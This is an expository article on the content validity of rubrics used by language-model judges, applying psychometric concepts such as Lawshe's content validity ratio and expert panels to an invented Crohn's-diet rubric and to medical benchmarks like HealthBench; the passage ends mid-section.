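# Content validity of the rubrics given to language-model judges

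## What a rubric does and what content validity asks of it

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades the answers of other models. Developers use judges where no program can check an answer against a known solution, as with medical advice, legal analysis or a research report. The judge receives the question, the answer and instructions for grading, and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and as rewards in training, so a mistake in the grading instructions can affect how the next model behaves.

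Those instructions are often a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, that the judge uses to score an answer. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational measurement and sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment. An analytic rubric gives separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and tone. An atomic rubric breaks the standard into statements so small that the judge only has to decide whether each one is true of the answer.

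A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still give the wrong verdict if the rubric leaves out something important or rewards something irrelevant. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and questionnaires, have worked on this problem since the 1950s under the name "content validity".

### From criteria to a score

The example used throughout is invented. A woman with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the digestive tract, asks a chatbot what she should eat. To score the safety of the dietary advice, the chatbot's developer writes an atomic rubric with five criteria.

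| Criterion | The answer… | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | names foods likely to worsen symptoms | 5 |
| B | advises seeing a clinician | 5 |
| C | asks about current symptoms and medication | 2 |
| D | gives a sample day's meals | 4 |
| E | uses headings and bullet points | 4 |

The judge can work through the criteria one at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for this kind of grading, send the judge a separate request for each criterion, so that its opinion on one is less likely to color its opinion on the next. The judge replies that the answer meets the criterion, that it does not, or that there is too little information to tell, and gives a short reason. The score is then the points earned over the points available:

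$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A tidy answer that meets A, B, D and E but never asks about symptoms or medication earns 18 of 20 points, or 0.90. An answer in ordinary paragraphs, without a menu, that meets A, B and C earns 12 of 20, or 0.60.

Many rubrics also include penalties. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions in law and finance, each with its own rubric, and gave every criterion a weight between −10 and +10. One negative criterion applies when an answer brings up an irrelevant section of the US tax code. The Autorubric formula subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the Crohn's rubric had a criterion worth −8 for telling the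 woman to stop her medication, an answer that did so would drop from 0.90 to 0.50. Criteria can also be rated on a scale instead of yes or no. In *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, the judge rates each requirement from 1 to 5, and the software rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1 before applying the weights.

A rubric's weights are as much a part of its content as its wording. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, the weights are based on finance experts' judgments of importance. The accuracy of the final calculation counts for 10.36% of the total and the correct file extension for 0.08%, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The Crohn's rubric has a much narrower spread, and its headings are worth twice as much as a question about the woman's medication. Because the points are added together, strength in one area can offset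 weakness in another. D and E together bring 8 points, more than an answer loses by naming no harmful foods.

"Coverage" can mean two different things. Rao and Callison-Burch report results on ResearcherBench, a benchmark of research questions, as a "coverage score", the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. In psychometrics, coverage is how much of the intended quality the criteria capture together, so an answer can score 1.0 on a rubric that covers very little of that quality.

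### Rubrics for one task and rubrics for many

The PRBench professionals wrote a new rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each question. Such rubrics can be very specific, but they are expensive. For *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts wrote rubrics for 872 legal problems, combining general criteria with ones tailored to the facts of each problem. Three experts worked on each problem in turn, and the annotation, including reference answers, cost roughly $154,000.

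The alternative is one rubric for a whole family of tasks. *MBABench-2.0* has 129 criteria, of which 93 apply to every spreadsheet and 36 only where the task calls for them. *Health-SCORE* (2026) derived its shared rubric from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with a rubric for each. It grouped criteria that expressed the same principle in different words and ended with 29 reusable criteria. It drew the initial set from one of HealthBench's seven themes, tasks involving health data, because leading models did worst there. That is a good way to find hard criteria, but it doesn't show whether the 29 also represent the other six themes.

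The two designs can go wrong in different ways. The writer of a single-task rubric may fail to foresee something that matters in the answer. A shared rubric has to suit questions that nobody has asked yet, so it tends to be general. *ActReview* says that its own fixed rubric captures the general requirements of the task but does not adapt to the particular paper under review. In a rubric for all dietary questions, Criterion A would have to become something like "names foods this person should avoid", which leaves the judge to work out what those foods are.

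### The construct, and two ways to miss it

In psychometrics, a construct is the quality that scores are meant to measure. In the example, it is the safety of the dietary advice. Content validity is the degree to which an instrument's content is relevant to its construct and representative of it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychometrician Samuel Messick applied the principles of validity to any method of summarizing performance, including work samples and portfolios. He wrote that a theory of the construct should guide the scoring criteria and rubrics.

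Messick named two threats to validity and thought both were present in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment is too narrow to include important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something outside the construct. The Crohn's rubric has both problems. It underrepresents the construct because none of the criteria A to E addresses the risk that a person who cuts out one food after another can end up undernourished. It also introduces irrelevant variance because criterion E gives a fifth of the points for layout, which has no bearing on whether the advice is safe.

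The two faults can combine. Suppose the plain answer also warns the woman not to cut out so many foods that she loses weight, and the tidy answer does not. The developer could delete E, add a criterion worth 5 points for the warning, or do both.

| Rubric | Tidy answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| A to E, as written | 18/20 = 0.90 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| E deleted | 14/16 = 0.88 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Warning added | 18/25 = 0.72 | 17/25 = 0.68 |
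| E deleted and warning added | 14/21 = 0.67 | 17/21 = 0.81 |

The tidy answer stays ahead after either repair alone and falls behind only when both are made. The judge decides every criterion correctly in all four rows. The arithmetic also shows that omitting a criterion gives the remaining ones more weight. *MBABench-2.0* does this deliberately when a criterion does not apply to a task, redistributing its weight among the others in its category. When a rubric's author forgets a criterion, the same thing happens by accident, and the headings get weight that should have gone to the warning.

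Whether a criterion is irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Messick's example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might seem irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but which American mathematics teachers had included in a broader construct called mathematical power. Similarly, criterion E could reasonably award some points for headings if the developer wanted to measure how useful the answer is to a tired reader on a phone. The purpose of the score matters too. Haynes (1995) gives the example of a depression questionnaire whose content may be satisfactory for brief screening but unsatisfactory for planning treatment.

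Every criterion in a rubric can be relevant without the set as a whole being representative. For example, five criteria about five different harmful foods would all be relevant to safe dietary advice, but together they would represent it poorly. A reviewer who only approves criteria one by one will therefore not notice what the rubric is missing.

### Why agreement can hide a missing criterion

To gather evidence about content validity, people who know the subject compare the criteria with a definition of what the criteria should cover. Content validity is easily confused with face validity, which is only the impression that an instrument looks right, often to people without training in its subject. The Crohn's rubric has plenty of face validity because it mentions foods, a clinician, medication and a menu, and someone skimming it would probably approve it.

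Reliability is a separate property, the consistency of scores across repeated runs or across graders. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three language-model judges with three human annotators on legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness much more than the humans did, with a coefficient of 0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at between 0.16 and 0.33. This is probably partly because the average of three people who barely agree is an unreliable standard. Even so, the judges' consistency does not show that they measured what the humans meant by comprehensiveness.

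In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the gap between consistency and validity. They edited scientific claims, sometimes changing only the style and sometimes making the claim outrun its evidence. A valid judge should change its verdict after the second kind of edit but not the first. Seven judges were run at settings that kept their verdicts unchanged for at least 90% of style-only edits. Across the seven, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of style-only edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim outrun its evidence.

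The criterion stayed fixed throughout that experiment, so the insensitivity came from the judges. A rubric with a gap produces the same pattern even with a perfect judge. Deleting the warning about weight loss from the plain answer leaves its score on A to E at 12 out of 20, on every run and with every judge.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes alignment with human judgments as the typical test of whether a judge is valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) classes this alignment as convergent validity, which is agreement between two measures of the same thing, and points out that the human judgments may themselves be invalid.

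Agreement between people and a judge can mislead, most plainly when both use the same rubric. In PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues report two good figures. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed. When experts and judges then applied the criteria to answers from 101 tasks, the best judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.605 with the experts, against 0.589 between one expert and another. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum.) Both figures cover only criteria that had already been written. The rubric writers were told to cover every aspect of a perfect response, and a second expert reviewed and edited each rubric. That review might have exposed missing criteria, but neither figure measures how often it did. Lawshe's content validity ratio, which measures how far a panel agrees that an item is essential, is also limited to items already written.

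Even when human graders work without the rubric, a high rate of agreement with the judge can hide the gap if few answers fall into it. Imagine 100 answers to the woman's question, 5 of which recommend a diet so restrictive that it could harm her. A doctor marks those 5 as unsafe, the judge passes them because they do well on A to E, and the two agree on the other 95. The developer can report 95% agreement even though the judge passed all 5 unsafe answers.

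People also respond to surface features. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on only the surface form of paired answers. The predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, where random guessing would match about half. In MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, they matched 67.4% of the human votes. If human graders like headings, criterion E could raise the judge's agreement with them, and a developer who tuned the rubric for agreement would have a reason to keep the criterion.

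### The dispute over the name

Psychometricians have argued for half a century about whether evidence about a test's content should be called validity. Messick objected that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, and that a study of test content involves no scores. In 1975 Messick advised colleagues to speak of content relevance or content representativeness instead. Twenty years later Messick made content one of six aspects of a single construct validity. The other five concern the processes behind the responses, the structure of the scoring, how far scores generalize, their relations with other measures, and the consequences of using them.

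The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidance from three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), also treats validity as one concept. It counts test content as one source of evidence for validity and avoids the term "content validity". The change had a practical motive, since according to Shepard (2016), reforms that began in the 1970s ended the practice of asking for one type of evidence per type of test, such as content validity for school achievement tests and predictive correlations for employment tests.

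Robert Guion, a specialist in employment testing, shared the doubts. He complained in 1977 that testers had reached judgments of content validity "too swiftly, glibly, and easily" and so accepted tests they would otherwise have rejected (quoted in Linn, *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, 1980). Guion still thought the underlying ideas extremely important, and set minimum conditions for accepting a measure on its content. The domain must consist of behavior with a generally accepted meaning, be defined unambiguously, and be relevant to the purpose of the measurement. Qualified judges must agree that the test samples the domain adequately, and the measure must be reliable. "Safe dietary advice" would be hard to define unambiguously. Fitzpatrick, in *The Meaning of Content Validity* (1983), went further. She reviewed the rival meanings specialists had given the term and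 concluded that each was better understood as some other concept and that the term should be dropped.

The term "content validity" stayed in use partly because of Stephen Sireci, who in 1998 set out four elements of it: the definition of the domain, its representation in the test, the relevance of the items, and the soundness of the process that produced them. In *Validity evidence based on test content*, Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014) accept the logic of Messick's argument but regard the dispute as one about terminology, and they keep the term because practitioners and the public understand it.

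That seems mostly right, since all of these writers want someone to check the content. But the critics have a point that applies to rubrics. Linn held that content validity is necessary but rarely, if ever, sufficient for the uses people make of scores. A rubric could contain every criterion it should, and a score of 0.90 might still not mean the advice is safe, perhaps because the judge fails to apply some of the criteria. The *Standards* also say that strong evidence for one part of an interpretation does not reduce the need for evidence on the rest, so a high correlation with doctors' verdicts does not excuse a developer from examining the criteria.

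The developer can do that before the judge grades any answers, but needs a definition of the domain to compare the criteria against. Linn called writing that definition the most crucial and most difficult step, and noted that some people consider it hopeless for all but trivial domains.

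## Defining what the rubric must cover

A domain definition states in writing what belongs to the construct and what does not. Haynes, Richard and Kubany advised psychologists in 1995 to define the domain and its parts, and to have others check that definition, before writing any items. For the Crohn's rubric, the developer might write:

Dietary advice for an adult with diagnosed Crohn's disease is safe if following it would not foreseeably worsen their symptoms, leave them undernourished or delay their treatment. Safety does not include how well the advice relieves symptoms, how easy it is to read or whether the person would enjoy the food.

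Under this definition, the points for headings are still irrelevant and the warning about undernourishment is still missing. Criterion D is also irrelevant, because an answer earns its 4 points for any sample menu, even a harmful one. The definition also limits the scores to advice for adults with a diagnosis, so a developer could not use them as evidence that advice to a child is good.

Under Standard 1.11 of the *Standards*, test developers should also justify how they specified the content, as well as describe it, given the construct and the people who will take the test. If they chose content for its importance, frequency or criticality, they should explain and justify those criteria too. UNC Charlotte's *Establishing Content Validity for Internally-Developed Assessments/Rubrics* (2024) quotes this standard for staff who assess education students.

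### Practice analysis and the table of specifications

Licensing boards have a well-developed method, called practice analysis, for deciding how much of an examination each area should get. A board lists the tasks that people in an occupation perform, then asks a large sample of practitioners how often they do each one and how much harm would follow from doing it badly. Ratings of frequency and harm often rank tasks differently. Most nurses give medicines far more often than they resuscitate anyone, so an examination planned on frequency alone would include almost nothing on resuscitation. The board has to choose how to combine the ratings and defend that choice.

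A chatbot's job has no human practitioners to survey. The nearest substitutes are records of what people ask and clinical evidence about what goes wrong, and interviews with patients may reveal harms that appear in neither. Practitioner surveys are also biased toward current practice. If doctors seldom discuss undernourishment with Crohn's patients, a survey of what doctors do will rank it low, however much it matters.

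The board records its decisions in a table of specifications, which crosses content areas with kinds of performance and gives each cell a share of the score. One for the Crohn's example could look like this, with invented shares in percent:

| Content area | States the risk | Asks about her situation | Directs her to care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foods that worsen symptoms | 20 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
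| Undernourishment | 15 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Medication and complications | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | 45 | 30 | 25 | 100 |

Criteria A to E fit this plan badly. A assigns 25% of the points to the top left cell, and the rest of that column has none. C assigns 10% to asking questions, a third of the plan's share. B assigns the plan's full 25% to directing the woman to care, but an answer can earn those points without telling her what should prompt a visit. D and E account for the remaining 40% and match no cell. Undernourishment, which has 35% of the plan's weight, gets no points unless B's general referral counts toward it.

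A criterion can be worth many points and still not affect how models rank, because the ranking depends on the criteria where answers differ. If every model tells the woman to see a clinician, criterion B adds 5 points to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The developer may still want to keep the criterion, since an answer without that advice would be worse.

The table also depends on what its author thought of. A developer who had never heard of undernourishment in Crohn's disease would draw two rows, fill them, and conclude that the rubric was complete. Any measure of coverage based on the table would not detect the omission, which is a good reason to have someone else check the definition first.

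### From a concept to criteria

"Safe" can mean many things, and the definition above uses one meaning without mentioning the others. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) treat the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement and make choosing a definition a separate step. They adapt a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It starts from the background concept, the broad range of meanings that people attach to a term. Systematization narrows this to an explicit definition, the systematized concept, and specifies what an observer could look for. Operationalization turns the definition into an instrument, which is then applied to produce measurements.

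Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator selects the groups, adopts a definition, and draws on research to identify patterns of language that fit it, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The indicator for each pattern is a count of how often it occurs, and the sum of the counts measures the amount of demeaning text. The evaluator then chooses annotators and writes their guidelines. In this hypothetical case, a colleague later points out that the patterns do not cover common slurs. More careful annotators would not fix this, because the gap is in the systematized concept.

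A developer can use the same levels to locate a fault in a rubric. "Warns about undernourishment" is an indicator, while the criterion's exact wording, its points, the judge and the scoring formula are parts of the instrument. If the definition doesn't mention undernourishment, the concept is too narrow. If the definition mentions it but no criterion does, the developer left it out when turning the definition into a rubric. If the criterion exists but the judge marks it wrongly, the fault is in the instrument, and rewriting the definition will not help.

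Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, an earlier version of the paper, that machine-learning researchers appear to go straight from background concept to instrument. Rubrics make this easy because a list of criteria already looks like a definition. This makes it harder for people outside the development team to challenge what a concept means. A patient who thinks "safe" should include safety for someone with a past eating disorder would have to argue over point values. A separate definition would let users, policymakers and members of marginalized groups dispute the meaning without first learning how the scoring works.

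The steps need not happen strictly in order. Wallach and colleagues expect cost and feasibility to force changes to the concept. People also often revise their criteria after reading actual answers, a pattern researchers call criteria drift.

### Covering an answer and covering a field

A task's rubric must cover what matters in an answer to that task, and a benchmark's tasks and rubrics together must cover the field that its overall score is meant to describe. A benchmark can meet one requirement without meeting the other. A thousand questions about rashes, each with a perfect rubric, would provide no evidence about advice on Crohn's disease. Another benchmark could sample every disease in proportion to how often people ask about it, but score only courtesy and whether the answer advises seeing a doctor. UNC Charlotte warns its staff that a well-designed rubric cannot correct for a poorly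 designed assessment, and tells them to examine the choice of tasks as well.

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, is a large attempt at both levels. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, describes how the team built it. Physicians listed types of situation, and a language-model pipeline turned these into most of the 5,000 conversations. The rest came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from common health searches. Then 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. They could decide what a good answer should contain, what it should avoid, and how many points each item was worth, from -10 to 10. Another 34 criteria, which several physicians validated, cover critical behaviors such as sending someone to emergency care.

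Each criterion belongs to one of five axes (accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness or instruction following), and each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The overall score is an average over conversations, so the number of conversations in a theme sets its weight, like a topic's share in a table of specifications. The counts below come from *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025).

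| Theme | Conversations | Share of score |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,098 | 22.0% |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,070 | 21.4% |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | 18.4% |
| Context seeking | 594 | 11.9% |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | 9.6% |
| Health data tasks | 477 | 9.5% |
| Response depth | 360 | 7.2% |

The themes and axes mostly describe how a chatbot should behave, and they correspond to the columns of the Crohn's table. Neither the themes nor the axes divide medicine by disease or kind of patient, so the rows depend on which situations the physicians listed and which searches the team drew on.

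Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, had a language model label 18,707 consumer queries from six benchmarks by topic, purpose and patient. Two physicians found 97% of the labels they checked reasonable. Of the 3,692 queries from HealthBench, 115 were about diet and 9 were about inflammatory bowel disease, which includes Crohn's. The purpose of 8.0% was to manage an existing condition, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States.

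The comparison with office visits is rough, since people may ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a doctor. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks can't show whether models do worse on the rare topics. That seems right for Crohn's disease. With nine conversations, changing one answer's score from 0 to 1 moves the average by 11 percentage points. A high HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence about this woman's question, even if all nine rubrics are perfect.

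### Taking HealthBench to other countries

The rubrics for single tasks have drawn criticism too. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) used HealthBench to evaluate Myna Bolo, a chatbot that gives sexual and reproductive health information to women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 questions and scored consistently low. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it recommended low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu and katla, but the criterion required a list of fish from the American market. When asked what an IUD costs, it gave prices in rupees and explained that government hospitals charge nothing, but the criterion required American insurance rules and a price in dollars.

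The two reviewers who analyzed the answers were co-authors, and they give examples of the problem but don't count how often it occurred. In one of the less convincing examples, a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier and was crying every day asked for medicines, perhaps herbal ones. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and consulting a doctor. The reviewers object that the criterion required the answer to name antidepressants, but a clinician in Mumbai might also find Myna Bolo's answer insufficient.

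Hisada and colleagues had a language model judge whether HealthBench's scenarios and rubrics would suit Japanese medicine. It rated 82.1% of the scenarios directly applicable, compared with only 39.1% of the rubrics. People in different countries apparently ask similar questions, but a good answer depends on local drugs, guidelines and services.

The 39.1% figure probably makes the criteria look worse than they are. The model seems to have given one label to each whole rubric, since the counts for rubrics add up to 5,000, and no physician checked the labels. A single foreign hotline number could therefore count against all the other criteria in its rubric. If each rubric had ten criteria, roughly HealthBench's average, and faults were scattered at random, only 9% of criteria would need changing for about 39% of rubrics to be free of faults, since $0.91^{10} \approx 0.39$.

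Work with physicians points to a higher figure than 9%, though on a selected sample. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 patient consultations for Japan, chosen so that some would need heavy editing. Of the 1,022 finished criteria, 335 (about a third) were adaptations to Japanese healthcare. The team also had a judge grade identical answers with both the translated and the adapted criteria. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed, compared with 7.3% when the judge regraded unchanged criteria.

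One of those consultations, about acute chest pain, came from a conversation in Brazilian Portuguese. A criterion worth 9 points required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers met the translated criterion, while 48 met an adapted version that required Japan's 119. The original criterion suited Brazil but became wrong when the intended population changed. For this reason, Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluators must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. Recruiting physicians from 60 countries does not remove this need, because each criterion may still fit only the place its author had in mind.

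More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics and had nothing to do with geography. One rubric deducted 8 points for giving desirable first-aid instructions. Another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication, apparently because nobody had reconciled the criteria contributed by several physicians.

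*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark with rubrics generated from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for ranking one point above another and no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. Criteria can still have support when a benchmark does not explain them. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, checks the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a companion benchmark based on clinicians' conversations. After setting aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting, it estimates conservatively that guidelines support 86% of the rest, and it finds that they contradict 28 criteria. This is good evidence that most of the criteria are relevant, but not that they are representative, because the check started from the criteria and did not look for guideline recommendations that no criterion covered.

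### Thirty criteria for every case

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, classifies its cases by 36 medical specialties and 12 kinds of task. Each case has exactly 30 equally weighted criteria, whereas HealthBench's rubrics vary in length, with a median of 11 criteria, and carry positive and negative weights. Zheng, Li and colleagues chose 30 after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria. Rubrics with too few criteria missed core content, and rubrics with too many spread the score over minor details.

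The physicians combined case-specific criteria with general ones, which they could draw from a bank of 73. The bank defines only part of the domain, and its definition is explicitly local. It favors Chinese guidelines over foreign ones and rules out recommending drugs that China's regulator has not approved. The mix of general and specific criteria affects the scores. Across 11 models, answers met recurring criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety compliance 60.2% of the time, but met criteria on the clinical content of the case only 38.8% of the time. A physician who reached 30 criteria by adding general ones therefore probably made the case easier. Simpler cases have a higher proportion of general criteria, which may partly explain why the models scored higher on them.

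With equal weights, failing to mention an emergency costs no more than failing to be courteous. Zheng and colleagues try to prevent answers from collecting credit for scattered easy points by giving nothing below 10 criteria. For an answer that meets $s$ of the 30,

$$\text{credit} = \frac{\max(0,\; s - 9)}{21}$$

An answer that meets any 20 criteria receives 11/21, or 0.52, even if it omits the most important warning. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect the severity of errors, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

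The specialty labels show which parts of the field the benchmark covers, but they do not make the selection of cases representative. About 1,800 of the cases came from 100 attending physicians at tertiary hospitals, the top tier of China's system, where patients differ from those at a village clinic. The team also excluded cases on which answers from three leading models scored above 50%. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but it means the mix of cases depends partly on those models' weaknesses.

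The threshold of 10 came from doctors' own performance. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians scored them with the same rubrics. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria. The doctors may have written briefly and left out things they would have told a patient in person. Many of the 30 criteria may also describe things a good answer does not need. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right.

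## Asking a panel whether each criterion belongs

Once the developer has a written definition of safe dietary advice, other people can compare the rubric with it. The developer recruits a panel of people who know the subject, gives them the definition and the criteria, and has each of them rate every criterion independently. The developer then computes how far the panelists agree, rewrites or drops the criteria that did badly, and sends the revised list back to the panel.

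Researchers often fill a panel with people they know. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) had its items checked by seven people from the researchers' professional network. To qualify, a panelist needed only one peer-reviewed paper on value alignment or on building scales, and two of the seven did not rate their expertise above the midpoint in either subject. For the Crohn's rubric, suppose the developer finds a panel of ten, made up of dietitians, gastroenterologists and specialist nurses.

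The rating question has to name the construct. The developer might ask, "For an answer to this woman to be safe, as defined here, is it essential that it does this, useful but not essential, or not necessary?" Panelists answer separately so that a senior doctor who speaks first does not sway the rest, and they get a box for comments. *QISCIT* (2025), a test of quantum information science, also had its 11 experts answer every test question and used their mistakes to find confusing items. A rubric's developer could similarly have panelists grade a few answers with the criteria before they rate the criteria themselves.

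When panelists disagree, the developer can use the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described in 1963. Everyone votes alone in the first round. A coordinator then circulates an anonymous summary of the votes and the reasons for them, and everyone votes again. The rounds continue until the votes settle or the group reaches a preset limit. Two gastroenterologists might change their votes on criterion D because a dietitian explained that a list of foods to avoid is hard to follow without a sample day's meals, or because they drifted toward the majority. The final count would be the same either way, so the developer should keep the first-round votes and the written reasons.

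### Counting the "essential" votes

The three answer options come from C. H. Lawshe, an industrial psychologist who published the content validity ratio in 1975. American civil rights law had recently pushed employers to show that their hiring tests were related to the job. Lawshe feared that courts would decide what counted as evidence if psychologists could not agree on it. If $n_e$ of $N$ panelists call an item essential, then

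$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is a rescaled percentage of panelists who vote "essential". It is 1 when everyone does, 0 when exactly half do, and −1 when nobody does. Here are invented votes from the ten panelists.

| Criterion | "Essential" votes | CVR | Chance of at least this many votes from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: names foods likely to worsen symptoms | 10 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
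| B: advises seeing a clinician | 9 | 0.8 | 0.011 |
| C: asks about symptoms and medication | 9 | 0.8 | 0.011 |
| D: gives a sample day's meals | 6 | 0.2 | 0.377 |
| E: uses headings and bullet points | 2 | −0.6 | 0.989 |

The last column is the basis for a pass mark. Suppose the panelists had no opinion and each tossed a coin to decide whether to vote "essential". The chance of at least $k$ votes would be

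$$P(n_e \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{j=k}^{N} \binom{N}{j}$$

If ten panelists voted by coin flip, nine or more would support a criterion 1.1% of the time (11 of 1,024 possible outcomes), and eight or more would 5.5% of the time (56 of 1,024). By the usual convention, a result must be less than 5% likely by chance, so a criterion needs nine votes (a CVR of 0.8) to pass. A, B and C pass, but D fails even though a majority supported it. With five panelists, only a unanimous vote passes, because the chance of five votes is 3.1% (1 in 32) and the chance of four or more is 19% (6 in 32).

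Lawshe printed a table of minimum values for different panel sizes. A colleague, Lowell Schipper, had calculated them, but Lawshe's paper did not explain how. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, suspected a mistake because the minimum fell as panels grew, except between eight and nine panelists, where it rose from 0.75 to 0.78. They could not reproduce Schipper's figures and published a new table. Its minimum for ten panelists is 0.520, so a criterion with eight votes would pass.

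Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, reproduced the old table almost exactly, using exact probabilities for panels under ten and an approximation for larger ones. They advise against using the 2012 values. Wilson and colleagues had misread the output of a spreadsheet function, which put their exact counts one vote too low at every panel size. They calculated their published minimums from a smooth curve without the usual correction for votes being whole numbers. The old table's minimum rises between panels of eight and nine because votes are whole numbers, and seven votes out of eight give 0.75 while eight out of nine give 0.78.

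Researchers still use different cutoffs. A team developing a Persian questionnaire on microplastics and health applied Lawshe's original 0.62 to ten experts. This gives the right decision, because eight votes yield only 0.6 and fall short. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) set a minimum of 0.71 for seven experts. Six votes out of seven meet it, but coin tosses would produce at least six votes 6.25% of the time, and the exact table requires all seven.

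### How large the panel should be

The pass mark reduces the risk of keeping a criterion by chance, but a small panel can easily reject a good one. Suppose 80% of all qualified clinicians would call a criterion essential. The first three columns below come from Ayre and Scally, and the last is calculated from the same binomial distribution with 0.8 in place of 0.5.

| Panelists | Votes needed | Chance of passing on coin tosses | Chance of passing with 80% support |
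|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.008 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.035 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.011 | 0.38 |
| 13 | 10 | 0.046 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.021 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.040 | 0.99 |

A panel of ten would reject this widely supported criterion more often than not. Its chance of passing more than doubles when a panel grows from seven members to eight, because it can then pass with one dissenting vote. A failed vote in a small panel is therefore a weak reason to delete a criterion, but a good reason to read the panelists' comments and perhaps reword it.

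The same rule becomes lenient with a large panel. A criterion would still pass if 14 of 40 experts thought it unnecessary. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* used 42 panelists, for whom the minimum CVR is 0.29, but set a stricter threshold of 0.429 in advance, which requires 30 votes. A criterion can beat chance without having broad support, so a developer with a large panel should decide beforehand how much support is enough.

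### Rating relevance on a scale

Many researchers, especially in nursing, ask panelists how relevant an item is instead of whether it is essential. Panelists rate each item from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant), and the item-level content validity index (I-CVI) is the proportion who choose 3 or 4. The QISCIT team kept items with an I-CVI of at least 0.78. *Validation of the Simplified Chinese Clear Communication Index Using Diabetes Education Materials* gives a common set of rules: an I-CVI of 1.00 for panels of up to five, at least 0.78 for larger panels, and an average above 0.90 for the whole instrument.

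The figure for the whole instrument needs care. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers computed it in two ways, often without saying which:

$$\text{S-CVI/Ave} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{I-CVI}_i \qquad\qquad \text{S-CVI/UA} = \frac{\text{items that every panelist rated 3 or 4}}{M}$$

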